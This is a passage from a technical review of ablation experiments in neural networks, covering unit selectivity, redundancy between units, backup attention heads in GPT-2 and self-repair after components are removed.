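Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, show why a control of this kind is needed. They grouped the units of several networks by how strongly the units were connected or how closely their activations were related. After removing each group, they measured the gap between the largest and smallest drops in class accuracy and compared it with the gap for random groups of the same size in the same layer. The gap was rarely larger than for random groups and often smaller. In VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, it was roughly 20–35% smaller, even though removing the groups reduced overall accuracy more than removing random ones. Uneven damage across classes is therefore not enough to show that a group of units is specialised.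 The result does not contradict the findings for single units, because the groups were not chosen for selectivity.

#### Predicting which class will suffer

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives stronger evidence against chance, although they ran it for a different purpose. They trained AlexNet on Places five times from different random starting weights. For each unit in the fifth layer, they recorded which class lost the most accuracy when they removed the unit. They trained a simple statistical model on units from three of the networks to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for every class. They then tested the model on units from the other two networks.

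The model correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38.08% of the units. Using the correlation between activations and class probabilities gave 38.28%, the match with visual concepts gave 38.67%, and combining all three gave 39.06%. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. Nothing about a unit could predict the worst-hit class this well if that class were mostly a matter of luck. Some classes might suffer more often whichever unit is removed, which would make guessing easier, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

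The scores for the three properties differ too little to support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the match with concepts predicts best. Two networks with 256 units each give 512 test units, so the scores correspond to 195, 196 and 198 correct predictions.

The predictions were still wrong for about six units in ten. One likely reason is that the model was trained on only 768 units, or about two per class. Another is that the recorded answer is uncertain, since a few images decide which class counts as the worst hit when two lose almost the same amount of accuracy. The class a unit responds to most may also often differ from the class whose accuracy depends on it most. Leavitt and Morcos note that the damaged classes in this study were not always the ones for which the unit was selective.

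#### Better ways to test a single class

A more direct check would be to split the test images in half, use the first half to find the class whose accuracy drops most, and measure that class's drop on the second half. A class that came out worst by luck would usually show little or no drop on the second half.

Training many networks is another way to separate real effects from chance. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, did this for pruning, which removes a large share of a network's weights. They trained 30 ImageNet networks with all their weights and 30 with half removed during training. Average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but in 170 of the 1,000 classes the change differed significantly from the overall change. The classes that did worse than average lost far more than the others gained.

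With the 5% significance threshold that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 classes would pass by chance. The 170 classes are well above that number, but when the team removed only 30% of the weights, 68 classes passed, which is not much more than chance would give. The method also doesn't carry over directly to single units, because a retrained network has no exact counterpart of a unit such as the bed unit. Splitting the images avoids this problem.

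### Training can spread a class over more units

Training also affects how much a class depends on one unit. Zhou and colleagues compared their standard AlexNet, trained on Places, with a version that used batch normalisation in all five convolutional layers. The batch-normalised network had similar accuracy, but removing single units did less damage to its worst-hit classes. This fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation makes units less selective and networks more robust to ablation.

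They also trained a version with dropout in the fifth layer, which switched off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. Any particular unit might be off, so spreading the information about each class over several units helps the network classify correctly during training. In the trained network, removing a unit from that layer damaged the worst-hit class far less than in the standard version.

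However, accuracy was 2% lower with dropout, and far fewer units in the fifth layer matched a visual concept. Removing single units from the fourth layer, which had no dropout, also damaged the worst-hit classes more than it did when the network was trained without dropout. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the fourth layer compensating by taking over some of the specialisation that dropout had discouraged in the fifth.

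## Are the units a class depends on the ones most selective for it?

The units a class depends on are often not the ones most selective for it. Bau and colleagues (2020) searched a scene classifier for the units that matter most for recognising ski resorts. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These appear in many other kinds of scene, so a unit can be selective for one of these visual concepts without being very selective for any class.

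### Ski resorts and twenty units

Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 classifier trained on the 365 classes of Places. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer individually and ranked the units by how much worse the network became at recognising one class. They then removed the highest-ranked units together. Because they ranked the units on training images and measured the joint damage on validation images, chance should exaggerate the damage less than in Zhou and colleagues' search.

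Their accuracy figures for a single class come from the balanced two-way test mentioned earlier, which gives ski resorts and all other scenes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of ski resorts accepted + share of other scenes rejected) / 2.

A network that never answers "ski resort" rejects every other scene but accepts no ski resorts, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The paper doesn't explain how it gets a yes or no from 365 class scores. The simplest rule would be to count a yes whenever ski resort has the highest score. With so many classes, the intact network should correctly reject nearly 100% of other scenes. A balanced accuracy of 81.4% would then mean that it finds about 63% of ski resorts (2 × 81.4 − 100). The published numbers fit this rule. The validation set has 100 ski resorts, and finding 28 or 7 of them with no false alarms gives exactly 64.0% and 53.5%, which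 are the scores after removing 4 and 20 units.

| Units left in the layer | Two-way test on ski resorts | Ski resorts found, under this rule | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | about 63% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | about 28% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | about 7% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | at least 55% | 2.1% |

The estimate in the last row is a minimum because a network that has lost 492 units may misclassify many other scenes as ski resorts. If it misclassified a tenth of all other scenes this way, it would have to identify about 65% of the real ski resorts to score 77.7%.

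Ski resorts are a typical case. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class, leaving the other layers intact. On average, removing the 20 units most important to each class lowered the two-way score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Within this layer, then, 20 units are nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class.

### Why the important units can have low class selectivity

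The 20 units that matter most for ski resorts also matter for other scenes. Losing one class completely can lower accuracy over 365 classes by at most 0.27 points, but removing these units lowered it by 0.7, so other classes must account for at least 0.4 points. With only these 20 units left, the network's overall accuracy was 2.1%. Recognising every ski resort and nothing else would give only 0.27%, so the network still recognised some other scenes.

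Listing the top 20 units for each of 365 classes gives 7,300 entries, but the layer has only 512 units, so classes must share units and the average unit is on about 14 lists. Any two classes may still have few units in common. If the lists were random, two of them would share 0.8 units on average (20 × 20/512). This helps explain why removing one class's top 20 units leaves most other classes nearly unharmed.

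A network can recognise a class by combining concepts that the class shares with others. For example, a ski resort has both snow and houses, whereas an empty snowfield has only snow and a village in summer has only houses. Bau and colleagues found that different combinations of units support different classes, and they describe the network as breaking scene recognition into simpler problems.

The class selectivity index can give such shared units a low score. Suppose a unit that detects trees has a mean activation of 2 in 150 outdoor classes and 0.2 in the other 215. Its highest class mean is 2 and its mean over the remaining classes is about 0.94, so its index is about 0.36. Another unit might respond faintly to some detail of ski resorts, with a mean of 0.2 for that class and 0.01 for all the others. Its index would be about 0.90, even though its signal is much weaker and the network may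 hardly use it. The index also assigns each unit to the class with its highest mean. For the tree unit, that might be a kind of forest, so a search for units selective for ski resorts would miss it.

A unit shared by many classes can still score high. The unit in the earlier example responds to forty classes, but its index can exceed 0.8 if it is inactive for all the others. Scores are lowest for units that detect very common things or that always have some background activity.

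Bau and colleagues also counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important. The units important to the most classes matched visual concepts best, and those important to one class or none matched them less well. This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that concept units contribute to many classes. However, the choice of reference concepts may contribute to the pattern. These are things people have names for, such as trees and windows, and many of them appear in many kinds of scene. A unit that responds to an unnamed pattern found in only one class would match poorly however consistent its responses were.

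Work on unlearning also suggests that units become less selective when more classes share them. *UnAct* (2026) presents a way to make a classifier forget a class by damping the channels most active for it. These channels turn out to be selective for that class, although the method chooses them without reference to the other classes. But they were less selective on datasets where more classes shared the same 512 channels. With the fewest classes, the chosen channels' share of the forgotten class's activity was 4.38 times their share of the other classes' activity. This ratio fell to 3.19 and then 2.54 as the number of classes rose. The datasets may also differ in other ways, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

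Even units chosen for their class selectivity may respond to something more general. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* compared the neurons that an audio model uses for similar classes in two collections of sounds. The neurons specific to trains in one collection overlapped more with the other collection's wind neurons than with its train neurons, probably because recordings of trains often have wind in the background. The neurons for coughing overlapped with those for dogs, perhaps because some coughs sound like barks.

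### Choosing units by their effect or by their selectivity

In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much damage removing them caused. The experiment therefore shows that a class can depend on a few units, but not that those units are selective for it. Morcos and colleagues instead started from selectivity and tested whether it predicts damage, without looking for the units each class needs most. The two sets of results conflict only if the units a class needs most are also the most selective for it.

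Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, studied a VGG-16 trained both to recognise individual faces and to categorise objects. Earlier work had found a set of units in this network whose removal mainly harms face recognition. Lado and Dobs ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by four measures of face selectivity and compared these rankings with one based on the damage from removing units.

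The closest match came from an index that compares a unit's response to faces with its response to other things, much like the class selectivity index, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). Lado and Dobs treat this result as agreement, so the correlation is probably negative because the most damaging unit has the lowest rank number. The other three measures ranked units similarly to one another but differently from both the index and the damage.

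All four measures nevertheless picked out units that carry information about faces. For each measure, Lado and Dobs trained a simple classifier to identify people from the activations of 96 units chosen by that measure. The classifiers did about equally well. But a classifier can use information that the network doesn't use, so this doesn't show that the network relies on those units.

Hayne and colleagues found the same gap between the information units carry and the information the network uses in their ImageNet networks. Simple classifiers could identify a class well from selective groups whose removal did little damage, including groups that respond less to that class than to others. The layer containing the most important group also varied by class. For bookcases it was AlexNet's third convolutional layer, where removing the group pushed the correct answer down by nearly 300 places in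 the network's ranking. For juncos, a kind of bird, it was the last hidden layer, and the drop never exceeded 60 places. A search within a single layer, like the one for ski resorts, can therefore miss important units in other layers.

Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, predicted which units a class needs without using either selectivity or damage. They scored units by how consistently they respond to images of one class. For each image, they added the positions in a unit's feature map one at a time, from strongest to weakest, until the pattern first contained a closed loop. A unit scores highly if loops appear in many of the images and after a similar number of positions each time. Unlike selectivity, the score doesn't compare classes, because it uses only images of the one class.

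Zhao and Zhang tested this on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, whose last convolutional layer also has 512 units. For the hognose snake, removing the 17 highest-scoring units cut accuracy on the class from 58% to 9%. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring 96% of units, accuracy rose to 92%, then fell to zero when they removed the last few. Other classes they sampled showed the same pattern.

The rise to 92% is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the test counts only images of hognose snakes. A network that answered "hognose snake" to every image would score 100%. Removing units that support competing classes could push the network towards that answer without improving its ability to tell snakes apart. The two-way test for ski resorts is more reliable because false alarms lower the score. Bau and colleagues found that removing the least important units can improve accuracy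 on that test too, so false alarms probably don't explain the whole effect.

The studies differ in how they chose or ranked units:

| Study | Basis for choosing or ranking units | Damage measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Class selectivity | All classes together |
| Kanda and colleagues | Class selectivity | Mainly all classes together |
| Hayne and colleagues | Class selectivity and strength of activity | One class at a time |
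| *What Do Neurons Listen To?* | Class selectivity | Each class |
| Zhou and colleagues, removing several units | Damage to the class | The same class |
| Bau and colleagues (2020) | Damage to the class | The same class and all classes |
| Zhao and Zhang | Consistency of response within the class | The same class |

Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time and found that selectivity carries some information about which units matter to individual classes. But selectivity isn't a reliable way to find all the units a class needs.

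### Units that matter to one class, to many or to none

Researchers can examine every unit in a small network. In 2019, Meyes and colleagues studied a digit network with 20 units in its first layer. One unit mattered mainly to the digit 1 and another to several digits. Four had little effect on anything, and removing one of them lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

Another unit fits neither description. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by 14.6 points, mostly through errors on the digits 1, 6 and 9, but the network still recognised many examples of each. The misclassified images of a given digit tended to resemble one another, which suggests that the unit responds to a handwriting feature found in only some examples of each of several digits. Class labels describe such a unit poorly, for the same reason they describe a snow detector poorly.

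Meyes and colleagues found that a different property, how much the distribution of a unit's incoming weights changed during training, was related to overall importance. Across 400 units from 20 networks, removing a unit tended to lower accuracy more if this distribution had changed more. The weights of the four unimportant units in the first network had barely changed. Accuracy was measured over all digits, so the relationship doesn't show which digits depend on a unit.

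Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to three larger networks, trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, then applied the same formula to the changes in accuracy for each class after removing the unit. A unit whose removal affects only one class scores 1 on this second index.

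They mapped the units, placing those that respond similarly close together, and coloured the map by activity, by selectivity and by the effect of removal. The three patterns differed. In the clothing network, for example, the units most selective for trousers were not always the most active for trousers. The team concluded that no single measure describes a unit's role.

That conclusion rests largely on comparing the maps by eye. In addition, the index for the effect of removal does not account for the size of the damage, so a unit whose removal causes only one image to be misclassified gets the maximum score. The index can also become extreme when losses and gains nearly cancel. If accuracy changes by 2 points on one class and by an average of −1.9 points on the others, the formula gives 3.9/0.1 = 39 before any rescaling. Some of the mismatch between the maps may therefore come from units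 whose removal has little effect.

### Measures of selectivity that disagree

The answer also depends on how researchers measure selectivity. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet. In the fc7 layer, the class selectivity index averaged 0.85, which suggests that most units strongly prefer one class. But on average, less than 0.25% of a class's images activated a unit more strongly than every image from the other classes did.

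The index often fails to distinguish one class from the others. Recalculating it for each unit's second-ranked class lowered the average in fc7 only from 0.848 to 0.831. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most, with 14 images.

Gale and colleagues also constructed artificial examples to show how the index can mislead. A unit that responds to only one image scores a perfect 1, although it misses the rest of that image's class. A unit that responds to every image, but always slightly more strongly to those of one class, scores only 0.06 even though it separates that class perfectly. They suggest such problems may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found highly selective units to be unimportant.

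Gale and colleagues did not remove any units, so they did not test this suggestion. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which would give a high score to a unit that is always slightly more active for one class.

The stricter measure has the opposite problem, because a unit can score low on it and still be important to a class. AlexNet has an output unit for goldfinches, and that unit's activation directly determines whether the network answers "goldfinch". Yet only 8.4% of goldfinch images activated the unit more than any non-goldfinch image did, because a few images of other things activated it strongly.

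Measures of concept selectivity can disagree too. In 2020, Gale and colleagues examined the units in three networks that best matched buses under network dissection. On average, these units were more active for ImageNet photographs of buses than for other ImageNet photographs, but none came close to separating the two. At least one had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most. Gale and colleagues think units like these respond to unknown features that are somewhat more common in one category than in others, and they note that this fits the damage to particular classes that Zhou and colleagues found.

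The same could be true of the units that matter for ski resorts. The unit labelled "snow" might respond to something simpler, such as bright white surfaces. It would still help the network recognise ski resorts and other snowy scenes, and removing it could reduce accuracy on several classes.

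## Why can a unit that does real work be removed without visible effect?

Suppose five units each add 1 to the score for a class, and the network chooses that class if the score is at least 3. With all five active, the score is 5. Removing any one unit leaves 4 and removing any two leaves 3, so the answer stays the same. Removing three leaves 2, and the network no longer chooses the class. Someone who removed the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, although the network needs at least three of them to recognise the class.

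These units are redundant. They carry overlapping information, so removing one changes the output little. Redundancy can be detected by measuring the interaction between units, which is the effect of removing them together minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In the vote, removing any one unit has no effect but removing three makes the answer wrong, so the entire loss is due to interaction. Testing pairs would miss this interaction, because removing any two units also has no effect.

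The interaction also depends on what the researcher measures. Each removal lowers the score by exactly 1, whichever other units are missing, so the score shows no interaction. The interaction appears only in the answer, because the network started with two votes more than it needed. The remaining units work as before, whereas in self-repair, later parts of the network change when an earlier part is missing, which offsets some of the damage.

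*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Each of its layers contains a block of neurons called an MLP. The task was to complete a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Ablating MLP1 lowered the lead of right answers over wrong ones by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216. Ablating MLP2 therefore lowers the lead by 0.517 when MLP1 is present and by 0.733 when MLP1 is already gone.

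Interactions can also be negative. If one block supplies another with its input, removing the supplier already does part of the damage that removing the other block would do, so removing both has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The paper found this for MLP0 and each of the three blocks after it. When a single removal has a small effect, the joint effect may therefore be large or small.

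### Removing many units at once

In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argued that we learn little about networks with many spare units by removing one unit at a time. They noted that Meyes and colleagues had often found that removing a pair of units did more damage than expected from removing each one alone. So they ranked units by a property such as selectivity, removed more and more of them from one end of the ranking, and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number at random.

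The experiments used small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 35 or 50 random starts for each design. The selectivity measure compares how often a unit is active for one class with how often it is active overall, using the class for which the two differ most.

When all the units of a network were ranked together, selectivity made little difference to the effect of removing them, as Morcos and colleagues had also found. In one clothing network with 200 hidden units, removing the 125 least selective units left accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of removing 125 at random. Selectivity did matter when units were compared within a single layer. In a clothing network with 100 units in its first hidden layer, removing the 80 least selective units in that layer left accuracy 15.2 points higher than removing 80 at random,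 and removing the 80 most selective left it 30.7 points lower.

Both results can hold because of the same pooling problem that affected Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figure. Units in the second layer tend to be more selective, but more of them can be removed with little effect. In the digit networks, removing the lowest-ranked 50 of the second layer's 100 units had a negligible effect. Suppose the first layer has units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, whose removal lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, and the second has units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, whose removal lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, but the two most selective units in the network matter least, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

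This can't fully explain the 2018 finding, because Morcos and colleagues found no positive relationship within layers either. They removed single units from a convolutional network, so the method or the type of network could explain the difference. The method alone probably doesn't explain it, because Ranadive and colleagues also removed many units at once, and selective units still mattered less in all but the last part of their networks.

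Amjad and colleagues also found exceptions among their own networks. Results were inconclusive with batch normalisation and with the sigmoid activation function, which maps inputs to values between 0 and 1 instead of setting negative ones to zero. In a clothing-classification network with only 20 units per layer, trained with dropout, removing the most selective units from the first layer did less damage than removing random ones. The team suggests that such a small network has too few units to dedicate any to a single class.

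The same experiments show that a layer can contain more working units than it needs. In one CIFAR-10 network, the last hidden layer had 500 units. The team had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify, but about 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. The layer before it had no such surplus. About 70 of its units were active, removing them disabled the network, and keeping only them preserved its accuracy.

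Measures that look at one unit at a time can't detect whether another unit could replace it. Two units with identical outputs both score high for information about the class, although one could replace the other if the later weights were adjusted. Amjad and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which each of two units carries no information about the class on its own, but the class depends on whether exactly one of them is active. Both units would score zero even though the network would need them both.

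### Six neurons and the word after "an"

The toy vote has a close counterpart in a modern language model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available 8-billion-parameter model, for small groups of MLP neurons that work together. For each of ten million pieces of text, they estimated how strongly each neuron influenced the predicted next word by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the word's log-probability changes with that activation. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and split the web of links into groups.

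They then tested the groups on other texts by ablation. To measure the effect, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probability p that the intact model gives each possible next word with the probability q that it gives after the ablation:

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q), summed over all words.

The KL divergence is 0 if no probability changes. If the intact model is certain of a word, a KL divergence of 0.06 means the word's probability falls to 94%, and one of 4.99 means it falls below 1%.

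One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the intact model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Over 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median KL of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues kept the six, along with four "always-on" neurons that influence many kinds of prediction, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The median KL was only 0.053. Within these layers, the group is both necessary and sufficient for most such predictions.

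To see how the work is split among the six units, the team tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing them on 100 texts where the group had passed both tests.

| Members removed | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The three in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

No single member is necessary, not even the strongest. The neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the group's function alone, since keeping only that neuron gives a KL of 0.68. But without it, the neurons in layers 5 and 12 are enough to bring the KL down to about 0.2. For the pair in the table, removing either one adds at most 0.01, while removing both adds 0.59, so nearly all of the effect comes from the interaction between the two.

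This test was run with all the other MLP neurons in the six layers already removed, except the four always-on ones. The figures therefore show how well the six neurons can replace one another when nearly all the others are missing. They don't show the effect of removing one or two of the six from the intact model, where other neurons might reduce the damage or make it worse. The earlier result of 4.99 comes from an otherwise intact model and shows that the other neurons can't replace all six.

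Shilov and colleagues call the pattern "redundant voting", and simple addition is enough to produce it. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the right word's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 6. Removing one, two or three of them leaves a lead of 4, 2 or 0, and the KL is 0.01, 0.11 or 0.68. Each neuron contributes the same amount, but removing the first has almost no visible effect because the right word was so far ahead. The neurons in the "an" group sit in different layers, so they may also affect one another, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from simple addition.

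Although some behaviours survive the loss of any single neuron, others in the same model can depend on one. Seven neurons in later layers help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta" in a passage about malware. In the same kind of test, removing one particular neuron of the seven raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37.

It is unclear how common such small groups are. With up to 128 neurons per group, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new texts. Groups made by shuffling neurons within each layer reached about 3%, so some of the 10.3% comes from having many groups to try. They also examined only the last position in each text and may have missed some groups because they had too little data.

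In another language model, whose neurons perform explicit logical operations, one unit separates function words, such as "the" and "of", from words with content. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating this unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 on the same logarithmic scale. The paper attributes the small effect to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training spreads each feature over many units. It recommends removing the feature from all of them at once by deleting the direction in the model's internal state that represents it.

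### Backup heads that look irrelevant

In the cases so far, the remaining units could have been doing what they always did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in GPT-2 small where the rest of the model clearly changes. The units are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three heads, called name movers in earlier work, write most of the signal for the right name.

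The intact model scores "Mary" above "John" by an average of 2.57. Together, the three name movers directly contribute about 2.52 to this margin, so removing them ought to wipe it out. It fell by only 0.28. Gong and colleagues tracked the direct contributions of all 144 heads:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 known backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
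| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

When the name movers were removed, the eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. To check that this response matters, the team removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, which took away a further 0.57 of the margin. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals.

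A backup head of this kind poses a problem for anyone who tests components one at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that such tests can fail completely, using a small constructed example. Let the strength of the right answer be

strength = q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is missing. A third component, n, is active but doesn't appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

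With the main component in place, q = 1 and the strength is 1 whatever b is, so removing either the backup or the irrelevant component n changes nothing. Small changes in their activations don't affect the output either, so both gradients are zero. If their activations are also equal, any score based only on removal effect, gradient and activation must be the same for both. If the main component is removed, q = 0 and the strength equals b, which is 1 while the backup is present and 0 if the backup is removed too. Removing n still has no effect.

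The proof shows that single removals can't distinguish the two in some possible networks. They may still work in real networks, where backups usually contribute something before anything is removed. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, for example, already contributed 0.57 to the margin. The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time. Without ablating anything, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers, and the backups came out near the top.

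Their own method measures each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. When a single component is removed, the growth equals the interaction defined earlier, as with MLP2, where the effect of removal was 0.517 before the other component was removed and 0.733 after. When several components are removed, the growth is the sum of the interactions of every order, so the method would also detect the interactions in the toy vote, where only groups of three or more interact. Zhou and colleagues' greedy search in AlexNet already used part of this idea, since it chose each unit after removing the earlier ones.

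The team scored each ranking by the chance that it places a random backup above a random other head, so guessing would score 50%. Ordinary single ablation scored 60%, and the best gradient-based estimate made on the intact model scored 67%. Ranking by similar activity scored 93%, and comparing effects before and after removing the name movers scored 94%. The before-and-after comparison scored only about 40% when the team instead removed three other heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the disturbance they caused. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

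### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components that seem to compensate for a removed component were already opposing its signal, and that the ablation merely releases that opposition. They argue that the word "backup" misdescribes this mechanism because it suggests a component that waits until something fails.

A small example shows how this can look like repair. Suppose one component adds 3 to a margin, and a later component subtracts a third of that signal, which is 1. The rest of the model adds 4, so the margin is 6. Removing the first component takes away its 3, but it also leaves the later component with nothing to subtract, so the margin falls by only 2, to 4. The loss is a third smaller than the first component's contribution, even though no other component has taken over its job.

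Removing a component completely can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only two points, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by degrees. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false but otherwise alike, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two neurons, which the team calls the core, carried a little over half of the signal for the verdict. The dose is a scale for how much of that signal remains:

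λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here v is the activation the experimenter sets, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Suppose a core neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 5 gives a dose of +1. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0, which removes all information about truth, and setting it to 1 gives −1, which signals to later layers that the statement is false.

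Setting this neuron to zero, the usual form of ablation, gives a dose of −1.5. This reverses the signal rather than just removing it, and does so more strongly than the false statement would. With other activations, zero could correspond to a different dose. The paper's title reflects the fact that every ablation gives some dose, and the choice of ablation value determines which.

The team then measured how much 81 later components contributed to the verdict at different doses. These components, which they call directions, include single neurons and similar small parts of MLPs and attention heads. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

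contribution = own + γ × λ,

where "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0 and γ is the slope.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution to the right verdict rose as the core's signal fell. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The other 16 were relays, which pass the signal on and weaken along with it. The team picked the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere.

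One neuron in Google's Gemma model shows this pattern. According to its fitted line, it contributes about −0.94 to the right verdict in the intact model, −0.22 when the core's signal is gone, and +0.51 when the signal is fully reversed. Most of its apparent help after an ablation to the midpoint therefore comes from pushing less strongly against the right verdict.

The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it follows a straight line. The team fitted each line to the responses at three doses and used it to predict the responses at two doses in between. The predictions captured 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But a curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the two new doses with about a sixth of the line's weighted squared error. The team acknowledges that the test doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves. Beyond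 a dose of −1, the response levels off, so the line doesn't fit there.

There is some evidence that the opposition exists before any ablation. The slopes tended to be steeper where a component's weights were better aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, and ablating a neuron doesn't change those weights.

### Where the two accounts meet

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small by disturbing two name movers and looking at ten heads in later layers. Seven heads, including several of the known backups, followed the line with negative slopes. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active.

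A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers contribute less. This is also true of a genuine backup, so the slope doesn't establish that the head was opposing the right answer. In the proof by Gong and colleagues, removing the backup lowers the strength by 1 − q. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0, that effect rises in a straight line, even though the backup contributed nothing at the start. The dose experiment can rule out a component that switches on suddenly, but not one that takes over gradually. To tell a backup from a counterweight, we also need to know what the component contributed in the intact model.

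By that test, both exist in GPT-2 small. As a group, the eight backups were already helping before the ablation and helped more after it, with their direct contribution rising from +0.57 to +1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, which offset slightly more of the loss than the backups did. These heads include a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. In the dose experiment, that head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. Released opposition fits this part of the repair well.

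In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared the direct contribution of the removed heads with the actual fall in the margin, in several models on the same kind of task. They divided the difference, which is the size of the repair, into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in all the other components, and the final rescaling of the model's internal state. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, removing ten heads triggered a repair of 0.97. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of it and changes in other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

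The 0.51 is the net change across all heads and MLP blocks other than the removed and copy-suppressing heads, so it could include other components that stopped opposing the answer as well as help from backups. The split is therefore better read as a minimum for the reduction in opposition than as a measure of the backups' help.

The balance also changes with size. Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a direct contribution of about 0.8 from models in the Pythia family, which share their training data. They then held selected heads at their normal outputs to stop them from responding:

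| Model | Fall in margin, all heads free to respond | Backups held | Backups and copy suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the rest of the network slightly more than made up for the loss. Holding the backups fixed raised the damage by 0.15, and also holding the copy suppressors fixed raised it by another 0.65, so most of the repair came from reduced suppression. The large model repaired much less, and its backups mattered more than its copy suppressors. It had less suppression to release, about 0.2 in the intact model compared with 1.1 in the small one.

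Released opposition explains why removing a component can hurt a model less than the component's apparent contribution would suggest, even if nothing else can do its job. Backups explain why removing a second set of heads can do much more harm once the first is gone. Spare contributions are enough to explain the "an" neurons and the toy vote.

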